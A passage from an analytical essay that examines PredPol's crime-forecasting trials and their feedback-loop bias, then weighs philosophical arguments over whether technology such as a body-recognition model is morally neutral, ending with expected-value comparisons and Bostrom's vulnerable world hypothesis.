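| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The algorithm was clearly more accurate than the analysts, but the aftershock idea may not explain most of its advantage. Much of the advantage probably came from the background rate, which identifies places where crime is always high. The algorithm used a full year of records, while the analysts in Los Angeles mostly followed the past week's crimes. In Southwest, 62% of the algorithm's squares were still in the same place 30 days later, compared with 3% of the analyst's.

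The evidence that the software reduced crime is weaker. On 510 days in three Los Angeles divisions, officers received either the algorithm's map or the analyst's, chosen at random, and did not know that there were two kinds. Mohler and colleagues estimated that patrols using the algorithm's map cut burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes per division per week. The estimate for the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

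But the 7.4% comes from comparing days when officers spent a lot of time in the marked squares with days when they spent little. The researchers did not randomise patrol time. Officers patrolled the squares when they had no calls to answer, so a quiet day could produce both more patrolling and less crime even if patrols deterred nobody. In a direct comparison of the two maps in the Foothill division, police recorded 346 of these crimes on 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler later conceded in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) that the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did.

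Mohler and Brantingham founded PredPol, and three of their co-authors on the 2015 trials sat on its board of advisers. *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* (2026), a review by the American think tank R Street Institute, points to this conflict of interest and finds that more rigorous tests have produced more modest results. After Atlanta piloted PredPol in two zones in 2013, crime there fell by 8% and 9% while it rose elsewhere, but the zones were not chosen at random. In Shreveport, Louisiana, the research organisation RAND ran a randomised trial of a different model that also forecast crime by place, and found no meaningful drop in property crime.

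### Plainfield, and what became of PredPol

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Two years later the American news organisation The Markup checked the company's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, a town of about 54,000 people. Plainfield suited the test because officials said they had never used the software to direct patrols, so the forecasts could not have led police to prevent the crimes they predicted. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that of 23,631 predictions made between February and December 2018, fewer than 100 matched a crime that someone later reported. The hit rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary.

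The company's own trial implies a similarly low hit rate. In Southwest, the algorithm marked about 4,680 squares over 117 days and only 46 crimes fell inside them, a hit rate of about 1%. Even a dangerous city block rarely has a burglary in any given 12 hours. A forecast can also be judged by the share of all crimes it catches. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) puts this at 34 of 336, or 10%, which is as good as the best result in Kent. The Markup still judged the software only slightly better than throwing darts at a map, and considered the 10% figure less useful because officers are supposed to reach a place before the crime happens. An officer who followed the forecasts would almost never have found a crime in progress, and the town paid $20,500 for the first year.

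Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product, but said it had bought none of the crime-prediction code. Long before then, Oakland had turned the software down and two other Californian cities, Richmond and Milpitas, had cancelled their contracts with PredPol, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*. In a 2014 survey of American police departments, 38% said they already used predictive policing and 70% expected to within five years.

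Crime prediction continues, and some of it now targets people rather than places. In September 2026 Techdirt relayed a finding by the news site 404 Media that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. The EU, by contrast, has banned some predictions about whether an individual will commit a crime.

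### How patrols change the records

Forecasting an earthquake doesn't affect whether it happens or whether seismometers record it, and the same is broadly true of weather. But a crime forecast can send police patrols to an area, where they may deter crime or uncover crime that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Either way, the forecast changes the data used to make the next one.

Drug crime is a good test because health surveys provide a second estimate of where it happens. Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the test for Oakland in 2016, and Isaac describes it in *Human in the Loop* (2018). They combined a national survey of drug use with a simulated population to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city, and found them spread widely. But Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016) reports that police recorded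 about 200 times as many drug arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard as elsewhere.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records. It would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents. When they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime in the squares they were sent to, the algorithm's estimates for those squares rose further above its estimates for the rest of the city.

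PredPol's defenders replied that the company did not forecast drug crime. Isaac answers by citing emails in which a PredPol lobbyist offered drug-crime predictions to San Francisco's police. The Markup (2021) notes that the simulation did not use any of PredPol's actual predictions, and quotes the company's argument that an algorithm without race data avoids civil rights violations. But leaving out race gives little protection where neighbourhoods are segregated and the records already depend on where police went.

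Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modeled the loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their simplest model, one officer visits one of two districts each day, with odds set by each district's share of past crime records. Suppose district A has 60 past records and district B has 40, but the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either. Over 100 days, the officer will spend about 60 in A and find 6 crimes, and 40 in B and find 4. The records are then 66 to 44, so A still has 60% of them even though the two districts have the same crime rate. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the true rates differ even slightly, say 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer eventually goes only to B.

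Crimes that residents report weaken the effect but do not remove it, because reports come in from both districts wherever the officer is. Suppose B has twice as much crime as A, and reported and discovered crimes count equally. A has a third of the crime, so it should get 33% of the patrols, but the formula in *Runaway Feedback Loops* gives it only about 27%.

They propose discarding from the data some of the crimes that patrols discover, and a larger share in the places police visit most. In the example with 60 and 40 records, the program would keep 40% of the discoveries in A and 60% of those in B. That leaves 2.4 from each district, which is right because the two are equally dangerous. When they simulated a year of policing in Oakland with PredPol's algorithm, its forecasts swung widely and missed the true rates. With the filter, the forecasts stayed near the true rates.

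### Did the Los Angeles trials produce biased arrests?

Brantingham and colleagues argue that these simulations have little bearing on software that learns from burglaries and car thefts, which victims usually report. They compared arrests in the Los Angeles trials on days with the algorithm's map and days with the analyst's. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly, and total arrests did not rise.

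Inside the marked squares, though, arrests nearly doubled, from 33 to 61 in Foothill, 34 to 57 in North Hollywood and 102 to 208 in Southwest. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to higher crime in the algorithm's squares, since arrests per recorded crime did not rise.

This is evidence against the claim that the software made arrests more biased than they already were. It can't show that the arrests were fair, because the result would be the same if the algorithm and the analyst both sent officers to over-policed neighbourhoods. In Southwest, arrests of Black people inside the squares rose from 71 to 158 while arrests of white people stayed at 6, but comparisons based on numbers as small as 6 are unreliable. The study also covered only arrests, not stops and searches. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a force trains the model on arrests or on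 crimes that police have discretion to pursue.

### Is the fault in the method, the data or the use?

The best argument against the method is that its formula assumes the forecast has no effect on the recorded events, which holds for earthquakes but not for crime. The formula has no term for patrols. Mohler and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that the model did not account for police interrupting a chain of crimes, and suggested adding patrol times and locations. *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* (2017) raises a further problem. Two burglaries on one street may share a cause, such as broken lighting, without either triggering the other. When some of those causes are unmeasured, this kind of model is hard to interpret even if the crime records are perfect.

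Lum blames the data in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. She argues that any reasonable model trained on Oakland's drug records would have made very similar predictions, so the results are "not an indictment of PredPol in particular". The filter that Ensign and colleagues devised supports this view, since it corrected the forecasts without changing the algorithm. But the filter relies on residents reporting crime in proportion to how much occurs, and victims in the United States report less than half of violent and property crimes to police. Ensign and colleagues accept that the filter may fail if reporting is not proportional.

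Others blame how the forecasts are used. "The problem with predictive policing is the policing part," the law professor Andrew Ferguson told The Markup. In Newark, New Jersey, a different method linked many aggravated assaults to vacant lots, and local groups used the results to choose sites for housing and to turn lots into well-lit green spaces. A forecast used to improve lighting can't inflate its own crime figures through arrests. Mohler and colleagues themselves suggested in 2011 that places with lasting crime problems would need a different response from places with a brief spree.

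Ferguson's argument works better for the formula than for PredPol. A list of 20 squares that lasts one shift is no use to a council deciding where to build housing, and it's hard to see what anyone could do with it except send a patrol. PredPol's designers largely settled its use when they built it, before any police chief signed a contract.

The formula's assumption about records is harmless until someone sends patrols to the predicted places and feeds what they find back into the model. Nobody can do this in seismology. In the Los Angeles trials, the software fed the reports back automatically, collecting new ones every hour and re-estimating its numbers at 4 a.m. each day. The earthquake model is therefore easier to defend than the policing product adapted from it. The people who adapted it share responsibility for the feedback loop with the police forces that ran it.

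## Is technology morally neutral, or can it carry values?

PredPol's software was useful for little besides sending out patrols. Many people would still call it neither good nor bad, and would judge only the police who acted on its forecasts. This is the neutrality thesis. If true, it justifies inferring that AI is itself neither good nor bad from the fact that AI serves both good and bad ends. Otherwise, that inference needs other support.

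### What the thesis claims

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the neutrality thesis as the view that technology is a neutral instrument that people can use for good or bad ends. The mathematician Hannah Fry extends this view to software, writing that no "object or algorithm is ever either good or evil in itself". Her example is GPS, which began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas.

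Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes Fry and then makes the claim more precise. "Technology" can mean a process, such as gene technology, or an arrangement of equipment and people, but the dispute is usually about artefacts, the objects that people deliberately make to do something. The values in question are moral ones, such as fairness. Defenders of neutrality claim that artefacts cannot carry moral values, which is a stronger claim than that they seldom do.

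The neutrality thesis says that technology cannot carry values, so one possible counterexample is enough to refute it. Opponents can therefore agree that a paper clip is neutral, as long as some other technology is not. Even if the thesis is refuted, showing that the Swin Transformer carries a value would take a separate argument.

A weaker version of the neutrality thesis holds that artefacts carry moral values, but always conflicting ones that cancel out. Heyndels doubts that anyone could add these values up. Another version, from Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn, allows that an artefact can change the moral assessment of an act. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, retells their example of a terrorist who presses a button on a suitcase. Ten million people die if the suitcase contains an atomic bomb and nobody dies if it is empty, although the terrorist's intention is the same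 in both cases.

Most philosophers of technology reject the view that technology is morally neutral, while many engineers assume it. Its best-known defender is the philosopher Joseph Pitt, whose 2014 chapter "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" takes its title from a slogan of the American gun lobby. He and other defenders make four basic arguments: artefacts do not act, the same artefact can serve opposite ends, nobody can find values in an artefact's material, and blame belongs to people.

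### Artefacts do not act

In *All Technology is Value-neutral, but Not Always Beneficial*, the computer scientist Iba (2014) uses a diagram from his own field in which each point is a situation the world could be in and each arrow is an action that leads from one situation to another. Suppose travellers can get from A to B only through C, and a new tunnel adds a direct arrow. People who want to be at B will probably take it, and their choice shows what they value, but the arrow itself is value-neutral.

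In Iba's view, all technology adds or removes arrows, as the tunnel does, and only people have values. He accepts that technology can still do harm, since some arrows lead people to places they later regret. He also allows that a sufficiently advanced AI might one day make value judgments, and that he would then have to reconsider. Otter Weather and Swin-BIDDS are not plausible candidates for such an AI.

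Iba is right that a tunnel has no desires, and few of his opponents disagree. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, point out that embodying a value is different from having one. A letter, for example, can be cruel without having feelings.

The diagram also has more moral implications than Iba draws from it. A city's camera network gives the police a new arrow, from "a stranger is marching" to "we know who is marching", and removes one from the marcher, who could previously cross the square and go home unidentified. Before any officer used the network, its designers had decided who would gain options and who would lose them.

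Some philosophers think both sides are confused. Kroes and Verbeek explain in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* that traditional ethics judges only agents and their acts. On that view, calling a gun bad is a category mistake, and so is calling it neutral. "AI is neither good nor bad" would then be true only in the sense that moral terms don't apply to AI at all. Developers would still be open to criticism, because designing and releasing a model are acts.

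### The same artefact serves opposite ends

Pitt defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act. Everyone who makes or uses an artefact brings such endorsements to it. The football stadium at his own university, for example, may stand for prestige to the president, while players see it as a step towards a professional career and some professors see it as a betrayal of what a university should be. An F-16 fighter is a weapon, but an engineer who hates war can admire how it turns. Pitt argues that it would be arbitrary to call any one of these the value of the stadium or the aircraft.

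The argument is at least as persuasive for AI. A mountain rescuer, a secret policeman and a doctoral student seeking a high benchmark score could all value the same body-recognition model for unrelated reasons.

Costa and Andrade reply that Pitt fails to distinguish what people do with a thing from what the thing is for. A chair is for sitting on, whether someone throws it at an enemy or pulls it out for a dinner guest. Its builder's motives don't define it either, since a carpenter who works only for the wages still makes chairs. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, adds that an object's material features limit how people can interpret it, so no one could mistake a dozen shabby benches for a monument to football.

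Miller also objects to defining a value as an endorsement, because concrete then can't contain a value and Pitt's conclusion follows from the definition alone. Miller prefers to define a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. Heyndels similarly distinguishes fairness, which people endorse, from their endorsement of it.

These replies work well for objects with one clear function, but less well for a network design, which can process air pressure maps and photographs equally well and has no equivalent of a chair's seat. Pitt's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that the Swin Transformer carries a value than against the same claim about his stadium.

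### Nobody can find values in the material

The American planner Robert Moses supposedly built low overpasses on the roads to Long Island's beaches to keep out buses, and with them the Black New Yorkers who depended on public transport. Pitt asks where on the blueprint anyone can see the racism. The blueprint shows the height of the overpass, but it also shows the depth of the roadbed, which nobody calls a value. He asks of values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?" and sees only bricks, stones and pavement in the finished structure.

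Miller reconstructs the argument for neutrality as follows. Artefacts carry values in an interesting sense only if someone can identify those values empirically from the artefacts. Nobody can do this, so artefacts carry no values, or carry them only in the trivial sense that every human product results from human decisions. The demand for evidence is reasonable, because without it critics could read their own politics into any artefact they disliked.

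Heyndels replies that Pitt's list of bricks and stones leaves out the artefact's function. A physicist can describe a dead car battery completely without calling it faulty. To call it faulty, a mechanic has to know what batteries are supposed to do. Historians can investigate functions by searching archives for a builder's intentions, and sociologists can do so by looking for effects that nobody intended. Heyndels concludes that defenders of neutrality describe artefacts as physical objects, while their opponents describe them as things that people made for a purpose.

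This reply is weakest where it moves from function to value. Archival records may show that a council put bars on its benches to stop homeless people from sleeping there, but they can't show that this was wrong. Pitt could accept every finding about the benches' function and still deny that anyone had found a value in them. But the same is true of actions, which defenders of neutrality do judge. Security footage can show a theft, but not that the theft was wrong. If this standard of evidence rules out values in things, it also rules out values in their uses.

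Miller goes further and rejects the demand that values in technology be identifiable. He argues that they are often effective because hardly anyone notices them. Heyndels agrees that they may be hard to notice but denies that this makes them impossible to identify. A programmer might be able to tell from the code of Twitter (now X) whether it boosts its owner's posts, even though people who can't program could not. Heyndels has the stronger argument, and it also applies to trained models. Nobody can tell from the weights of Swin-BIDDS what it is for, but its loss function and training photographs make that clear.

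### Blame belongs to people

Pitt suspects that people who find values in artefacts want an excuse. Machines don't make anyone do anything, he writes, so nobody can blame the machine. Iba similarly thinks treating tools as if they had characters leads people to give up responsibility for them, and he considers this perhaps the most dangerous mistake a critic of technology can make. A police chief, for example, might explain a wrongful arrest by saying that the system flagged the man.

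The claim that technology is neutral can also serve as an excuse. Miller notes that gun companies use it to disown what their customers do. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, admitted in his memoirs that he had exploited technicians' devotion to their work. He thought technology's apparent moral neutrality had left them without scruples. Costa and Andrade add that no court would accept the plea that a machine gun made the defendant shoot.

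Heyndels agrees with Pitt that only people deserve blame, and thinks this is a reason to talk about values in artefacts, because such talk reminds makers that they are responsible for what they make. Criticising a thing is compatible with blaming a person. For example, a car with bad brakes is dangerous, and its manufacturer is at fault.

In 2023, Pitt applied his view to AI, arguing that facial recognition programs had trouble identifying Black people because White programmers had trained them with biased instructions and data. Costa and Andrade reply that the programmers may not have been biased. A program can treat people unfairly even if everyone involved meant well, and in that case the only thing left to criticise is the program or the wider conditions that shaped it.

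### Politics by design

Langdon Winner used the Moses overpasses in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" as an example of a design that settles a dispute. A law to keep Black people off the beaches would probably have met opposition, but few people object to a low bridge. Winner also believed that some technologies, whatever the details of their design, require a certain kind of authority or at least suit it very well. Railways, for example, seem to need a central management that can give orders.

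Winner took the story about the bridges from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, and in 1999 Bernward Joerges disputed Caro's evidence, as did Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper. Heyndels notes that the neutrality thesis still fails, because it is a claim about what artefacts cannot do and is false if such a bridge is merely possible. This is correct, but the possibility doesn't show how often real designers do such things, so criticism of a real technology still needs historical evidence.

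Pitt also has an objection that doesn't depend on the history. If bus companies had responded by buying lower buses, the passengers would still have reached the beach. Miller answers that an unexpected outcome would at most make the builder's values harder to identify, and that people often correctly anticipate what a technology will do.

Winner's distinction helps to separate a kind of technology from particular examples of it. The objection to the low overpasses doesn't apply to other bridges, whereas a critic of railways is making a claim about every railway, which is much harder to support. It is easier to show that a technology needs a controller than to show what kind of controller it needs. Trains need somebody to coordinate them, for example, but that could be a dictator's minister or a board that passengers elect.

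### What designers meant, and what users did

According to Tollon's summary of *Can technology embody values?* (Kroes and van de Poel, 2014), an artefact embodies a value if its designers made it for the sake of that value and gave it properties that can help to achieve the value in suitable circumstances.

Their examples are a sea dike and a kitchen knife. Engineers build dikes to keep people safe from floods, so safety is part of the dike's function. A knife is for cutting. Cutting vegetables may make someone healthier, but health isn't part of the knife's specification, so the knife doesn't embody that value.

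Kroes and van de Poel also distinguish the value that designers intend, the value that the artefact embodies and the value that its users realise. Suppose engineers design a dike for safety but miscalculate, and it cannot hold back the sea. They intended safety, but the dike doesn't embody it. A sound dike embodies safety even if its keepers fail to realise that value by leaving the floodgates open and the town floods.

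Michael Klenk raised two objections to this account in 2020, both of which Tollon endorses. First, a designer's intentions lie in the past, so the account allows an artefact's value to disappear but never to change into a different one. Second, outsiders often cannot discover those intentions. Klenk imagines two engineers who make physically identical objects for different purposes, and asks whose purpose counts. Identical copies with different purposes are common in software. A charity could train a model to find lost walkers, and a ministry could use an exact copy to track dissidents.

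Heyndels answers that later purposes count as well. On most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not invent dynamite to kill people, but killing is one reason people kept making it. If designers had a good purpose and most later users have a bad one, the artefact comes to embody a different value. This solves Klenk's problem, but the verdict now depends on how most people use the artefact, which nobody can learn from the design alone.

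For Heyndels, a technology can also carry values when nobody had a bad purpose. In 2009, a video showed an HP camera following a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Heyndels argues that even if HP did not intend this, the camera worked against fairness because it contributed to a larger pattern of inequality, and that researchers can establish such contributions with ordinary data and statistics.

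Almost everything contributes to something, however. Heyndels concedes that a water bottle on a desk contributes to its owner's sports club and to the global economy. Someone has to decide which contributions matter morally, and Heyndels bases that decision on existing evidence about social inequality. This is reasonable for the camera, but the moral value seems to lie partly in the society around it, because in a country where everyone had the same skin tone, the same camera would just be a mediocre product.

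### What a thing makes easy

Klenk's proposal starts from affordances, the possibilities for action that a thing offers to someone. A desk, for example, affords writing to an adult and shelter to a cat. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the idea to explain perception. On Klenk's account, artefacts make some actions more likely in given circumstances, and they embody values when the actions they enable are valuable. A copied file therefore has the same affordances as the original for the same user, whatever the person who copied it intended.

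Klenk compares affordances with colours, which depend on observers but exist even when nobody is looking. To be red is to look red to normal observers in normal light, but a red apple is still red in a locked cellar. Tollon agrees, and adds that the same affordance can be stronger or weaker. Its *meaning* depends on a person's history and concerns. The same path can be just a way out of the forest for one hiker and the way home for another. An affordance's *force* depends on the design and on how human minds work. An assault rifle and a small handgun both afford killing, but Tollon thinks the rifle invites it more strongly. Force can also serve good ends. Tollon reports that participation in pension plans rose by 37% among eligible private sector workers in Britain when employers began to enrol staff automatically and let them opt out.

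How strongly an object invites an action can vary widely between people. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that a gun turns whoever holds it into a potential gunman. Miller carried an M-16 during about three years of non-combat military service and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. But Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew he would pull the trigger sooner or later. Anyone who wants to measure the strength of an affordance needs evidence about many users, such as the pension figures.

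Iba could accept nearly all of this. In his picture, an artefact that makes an action more likely has one arrow thicker than the rest. Klenk and Tollon call the thicker arrow a value, while Iba calls it a fact that matters to people who have values. They could agree completely on what a camera network does and still disagree about whether to call any of it a value. The affordance account also needs moral standards from elsewhere, because making an action easy is good only if the action is good.

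### Features with no innocent explanation

Under Miller's test, an artefact embodies a value if it has a morally loaded function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if nothing else could reasonably justify those features. One of his examples, from Eric Katz's study of the Nazi death camps, is the camps' furnaces. They had more openings than ordinary cremation furnaces, to burn bodies faster, and did not keep different people's ashes apart, so funeral directors would have had no use for the design.

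The test is strict, and Miller presents it only as a sufficient condition. It doesn't cover the HP camera, since nobody added a feature to make it fail. It is also hard to apply to less extreme designs, because a manufacturer can usually think of an innocent reason for them. Bars on a bench stop people from sleeping there, but they also help old people stand up.

Pitt says that all human decisions involve values, so decisions that produce artefacts are not special. Miller has a stronger reply to this charge of triviality, which is that artefacts last. If the story about Moses is true, his bridges went on enforcing segregation long after most Americans had turned against it. The New York subway's early engineers could have made it accessible to wheelchair users, but doing so now would mean digging up much of it again. Software can last too. As of 2016, computers from the 1970s with 8-inch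 floppy disks still controlled the American nuclear arsenal.

Miller also argues that the dispute has practical consequences. If death camps were neutral, he says, they would need to have good uses as well as bad ones, and engineers would have to weigh the two before refusing to build them. If the camps are evil in themselves, no weighing is necessary. But a defender of neutrality can deny that the camps would need good uses. Someone can believe that only uses are good or bad and also that every foreseeable use of a death camp is monstrous, which is reason enough not to build one. The neutrality thesis does change who has to think about those uses, because an engineer who believes that morality begins with the user may never ask what they will be.

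### One model at four levels

Suppose a city connects 500 street cameras to a body-recognition model like Swin-BIDDS. Operators can search for anyone on file. The software also has a function that lists everyone the cameras have recorded at two or more demonstrations. The police use the list to decide whom to question at home.

| Account | Method: Swin Transformer | Trained model: body recognition | System: camera network | Deployment: police question protesters |
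|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt and Iba | None | None | None in the equipment, only in the people who design and run it | In the decisions of the police |
| Winner | None | None until someone controls a gallery | In the need for a controller, and in the loss of anonymous protest | In the authority that the police exercise |
| Kroes and van de Poel | None, because its purpose is to process images | Doubtful, because identifying people resembles cutting more than safety | In the purposes written into the specification | In the values realised, which may differ from those intended |
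| Klenk and Tollon | Very little, because it helps almost any project | In making it easier to identify people without their knowledge | In letting one operator follow many people | In the same actions, which police rules make easier or harder |
| Miller | None | No verdict, because rescuers need the same features | In the list of repeat protesters, which has no innocent purpose | In the acts of the police, and in equipment that will outlast them |
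| Heyndels | None that anyone has identified | In its intended function, and in any unfair pattern of errors | In its contribution to the control of protest | In what the police intend, and in effects that nobody intended |

The table applies each account to a case not discussed in the original work, and some of the entries are open to dispute, though few at the level of the method. The Swin Transformer's windows exist to save computation, which is equally useful for analyzing clouds and crowds. Its design settles no political question and requires no particular authority. Only the affordance account implies that the method carries any values, because a method that needs less computation makes every project built on it slightly easier, including the bad ones.

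The accounts disagree most about the trained model. Its designers made it to recognise the same person at long range and in different clothes. Kroes and van de Poel could treat this function like a knife's cutting, which serves safety in one case and repression in another. But a cook can use a knife without affecting anyone else, while every use of the model on a stranger affects that person's privacy, even when there is a good reason for it. If privacy belongs in the description of the function, the model looks more like a key that opens other people's doors. Locksmiths and burglars can both use such a key, but the law and most people treat it with more suspicion than an ordinary one.

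The list of people who have attended two demonstrations makes the network harder to defend as neutral, because mountain rescuers don't need that information. Miller's test and the design account give the same verdict, provided that the people who specified the list wanted to discourage protest. A defender might say that the list helps to find violent offenders who travel between marches. It would then matter whether the software recorded violence or only attendance, which an auditor could check.

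Even Pitt and Iba can condemn the police who question peaceful protesters at home, and the managers who ordered the list, because ordering software is an act. They disagree with the other accounts about whether anything is left to criticise once the managers and the police have gone. If the next police chief is scrupulous and never opens the list, it will still be there for the chief after that, which is a good reason to remove it and to say that something is wrong with the network itself.

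### Do good and bad uses make a thing neutral?

The step from "both good and bad uses" to "neither good nor bad" fails whether or not the neutrality thesis is true.

If Pitt and Iba are right that no artefact can carry a moral value, then Swin-BIDDS is neutral, but not because it has both good and bad uses. A device that could only harm people would be just as neutral. Pointing out that Swin-BIDDS could help find lost walkers and also help harass protesters therefore adds nothing to the argument for its neutrality.

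If some artefacts do carry values, having both good and bad uses doesn't show that an artefact carries none. A dike can protect an invading army's camp, but people built it to keep a town safe. Costa and Andrade argue that harmful things can likewise have a good use and still have a bad function. Miller observes that slavery produced economic growth, and that nobody concludes from this that slavery was neutral.

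A technology may also affect its good and bad uses unevenly. Suppose that tracing one person through the city takes police 20 hours without the network and six minutes with it. They would have spent the 20 hours on a lost child anyway, so the network helps them find the child sooner. Tracing 1,000 marchers would have taken 20,000 hours, and no force would have tried. With the network it takes 100. The time saved per person is the same, but the network speeds up a good use and makes a bad one practical for the first time. Faster searches could also make new good uses possible, such as looking for missing adults whom police now have no time to trace. Which effect is larger depends on how police behave, and this can't be determined by examining the model.

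The inference would be sound with a stronger premise. If people made a thing for no purpose that favours good or bad ends, and it makes neither kind noticeably easier than the other, then it is neutral in any sense that matters for judging it. The Swin Transformer plausibly meets that standard, because weather forecasting and body recognition have almost nothing in common except the arithmetic, so there is no shared purpose or effect to judge. Whether research money has pushed methods like it towards surveillance is a separate question.

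Every use of a body-recognition model involves identifying a person from the shape of their body, often without asking them. The model works equally well on a lost walker who would gladly have agreed and a protester who would have refused. An argument that the model is neutral would have to start from that fact. A good weather forecast made with the same network design doesn't show that it is neutral.

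## Can a technology be judged by the balance of its uses?

Someone who denies that tools carry moral values can still ask whether people are better off with a particular tool than without it. Iba, who considers all technology value-neutral, accepts that some of it does harm. On this approach, people can call a technology good or bad for its effects, as they would a harvest or a drought, even if the technology itself carries no moral values. To do so, they need to know how often people use it well or badly and how much each use matters.

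### Mixed uses on both sides

Forecasting and identifying people both have good and bad uses, although comparing Otter Weather with Swin-BIDDS makes forecasting look like the good use and identification the bad one.

An oil company can use a weather forecast to choose a calm week for drilling at sea, which makes it cheaper to extract the fuels that warm the climate. An army can use the same forecast to time an attack. Armies have also tried to change the weather. During the Vietnam War, American forces seeded clouds, scattering particles into them to bring on rain. Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development* describes the technique as limited and unreliable. A 1977 treaty, the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), prohibits military weather modification with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, and nobody has yet made weather modification useful in war. It is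 a different technology from forecasting, but anyone trying to steer a storm would first need to forecast its path.

Environmental forecasts can also be about people. *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance* (Machen and Pearce, 2025) describes machine learning that forecasts conflicts over water 12 months ahead. Such forecasts might help prevent fighting, but they also mark some places as trouble spots and may draw attention away from whoever caused a water shortage.

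Monitoring also has protective uses. Satellite images can reveal illegal logging or pollution that regulators have missed. Indigenous communities can use digital monitoring to document their ties to their land, but Machen and Pearce warn that others can use it to watch those communities and automate violence against them. They argue that more visibility improves accountability only where governance is strong. For example, a satellite image of a cleared forest does little to hold loggers accountable if the ministry that receives it sides with them.

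Public health agencies also need to monitor people to find out where a disease is spreading. Northeastern University School of Law's *Don't Use Face Recognition to Fight COVID* summarises an op-ed by the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger, who want to ban facial recognition. They argued that the pandemic called for disease surveillance but not for facial recognition.

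### Adding up the uses

The standard way to weigh mixed outcomes is to calculate an expected value:

value in a society = sum over uses of (probability of the use × worth of the use)

The worth of a use is how much better or worse off it leaves people than they would be without the tool.

In an invented example, a face-search tool compares a photograph with a gallery of known people. Its value, in arbitrary units, is +10 when police use it well, to find missing people and violent suspects, and −30 when they abuse it, to track the government's critics. In a country with independent courts and a free press, the probability of abuse is 0.1, so the tool's expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. In a country where the police answer to one political party, the probability is 0.6, and the expected value is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 30 = −14.

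Two more invented tools are a weather model and an app that tells anyone the name of a stranger in the street. The weather model is worth +20 when people use it well and −5 when they abuse it. The app is worth +2 and −60, because it offers most users little beyond convenience but helps stalkers a great deal.

| Invented tool | Worth if used well | Worth if abused | Value if abuse has probability 0.1 | Value if abuse has probability 0.6 | Break-even probability of abuse |
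|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | +20 | −5 | +17.5 | +5 | 80% |
| Face search for police | +10 | −30 | +6 | −14 | 25% |
| App that names strangers | +2 | −60 | −4.2 | −35.2 | 3% |

The last column gives the probability of abuse, p, at which gains and losses cancel out. If a good use brings a gain of G and an abuse a loss of H, this happens when G × (1 − p) = H × p, so p = G ÷ (G + H). For the face-search tool, p is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%.

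Technologies fall into three classes according to their break-even points. The weather model is good in most settings, because it is hard to imagine a country abusing four out of five forecasts. Whether the face-search tool is good depends on the setting. The app is bad in most settings, because few societies could keep abuse below 3%.

This is another reason to doubt that a technology is neutral just because it has both good and bad uses. All three tools have both kinds of use, but each scores zero only at its break-even point. The face-search tool, for example, is neutral only in a country where the probability of abuse is exactly 25%.

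### Inventions that would be bad almost anywhere

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares research to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

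His main example is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. If anyone could build a bomb at home, hardly anyone would want to, but those few could still cause a disaster. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to destroy a city. Among a million people, the chance that at least one wants to is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. Among 8 billion people, about 8,000 would want to. A technology can therefore be disastrous on balance even if almost no one uses it.

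The words "by default" in Bostrom's definition refer to a world where states can't reliably stop crimes before they happen, no institution can make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have widely varying motives. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition, but he considers it an open question whether this is true. So even a black ball is bad relative to a setting, although everyone now lives in that setting.

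Surveillance is one way to change the setting. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers check anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. He acknowledges that such a system could help despots suppress rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs unable to hide. In most settings, those dangers would surely make it a bad technology. In a world where anyone could build a nuclear bomb, though, it might prevent cities from being destroyed. Bostrom does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers overall. If he is right, the value of surveillance depends on what other technologies exist as well as on who governs.

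### Changing the order of inventions

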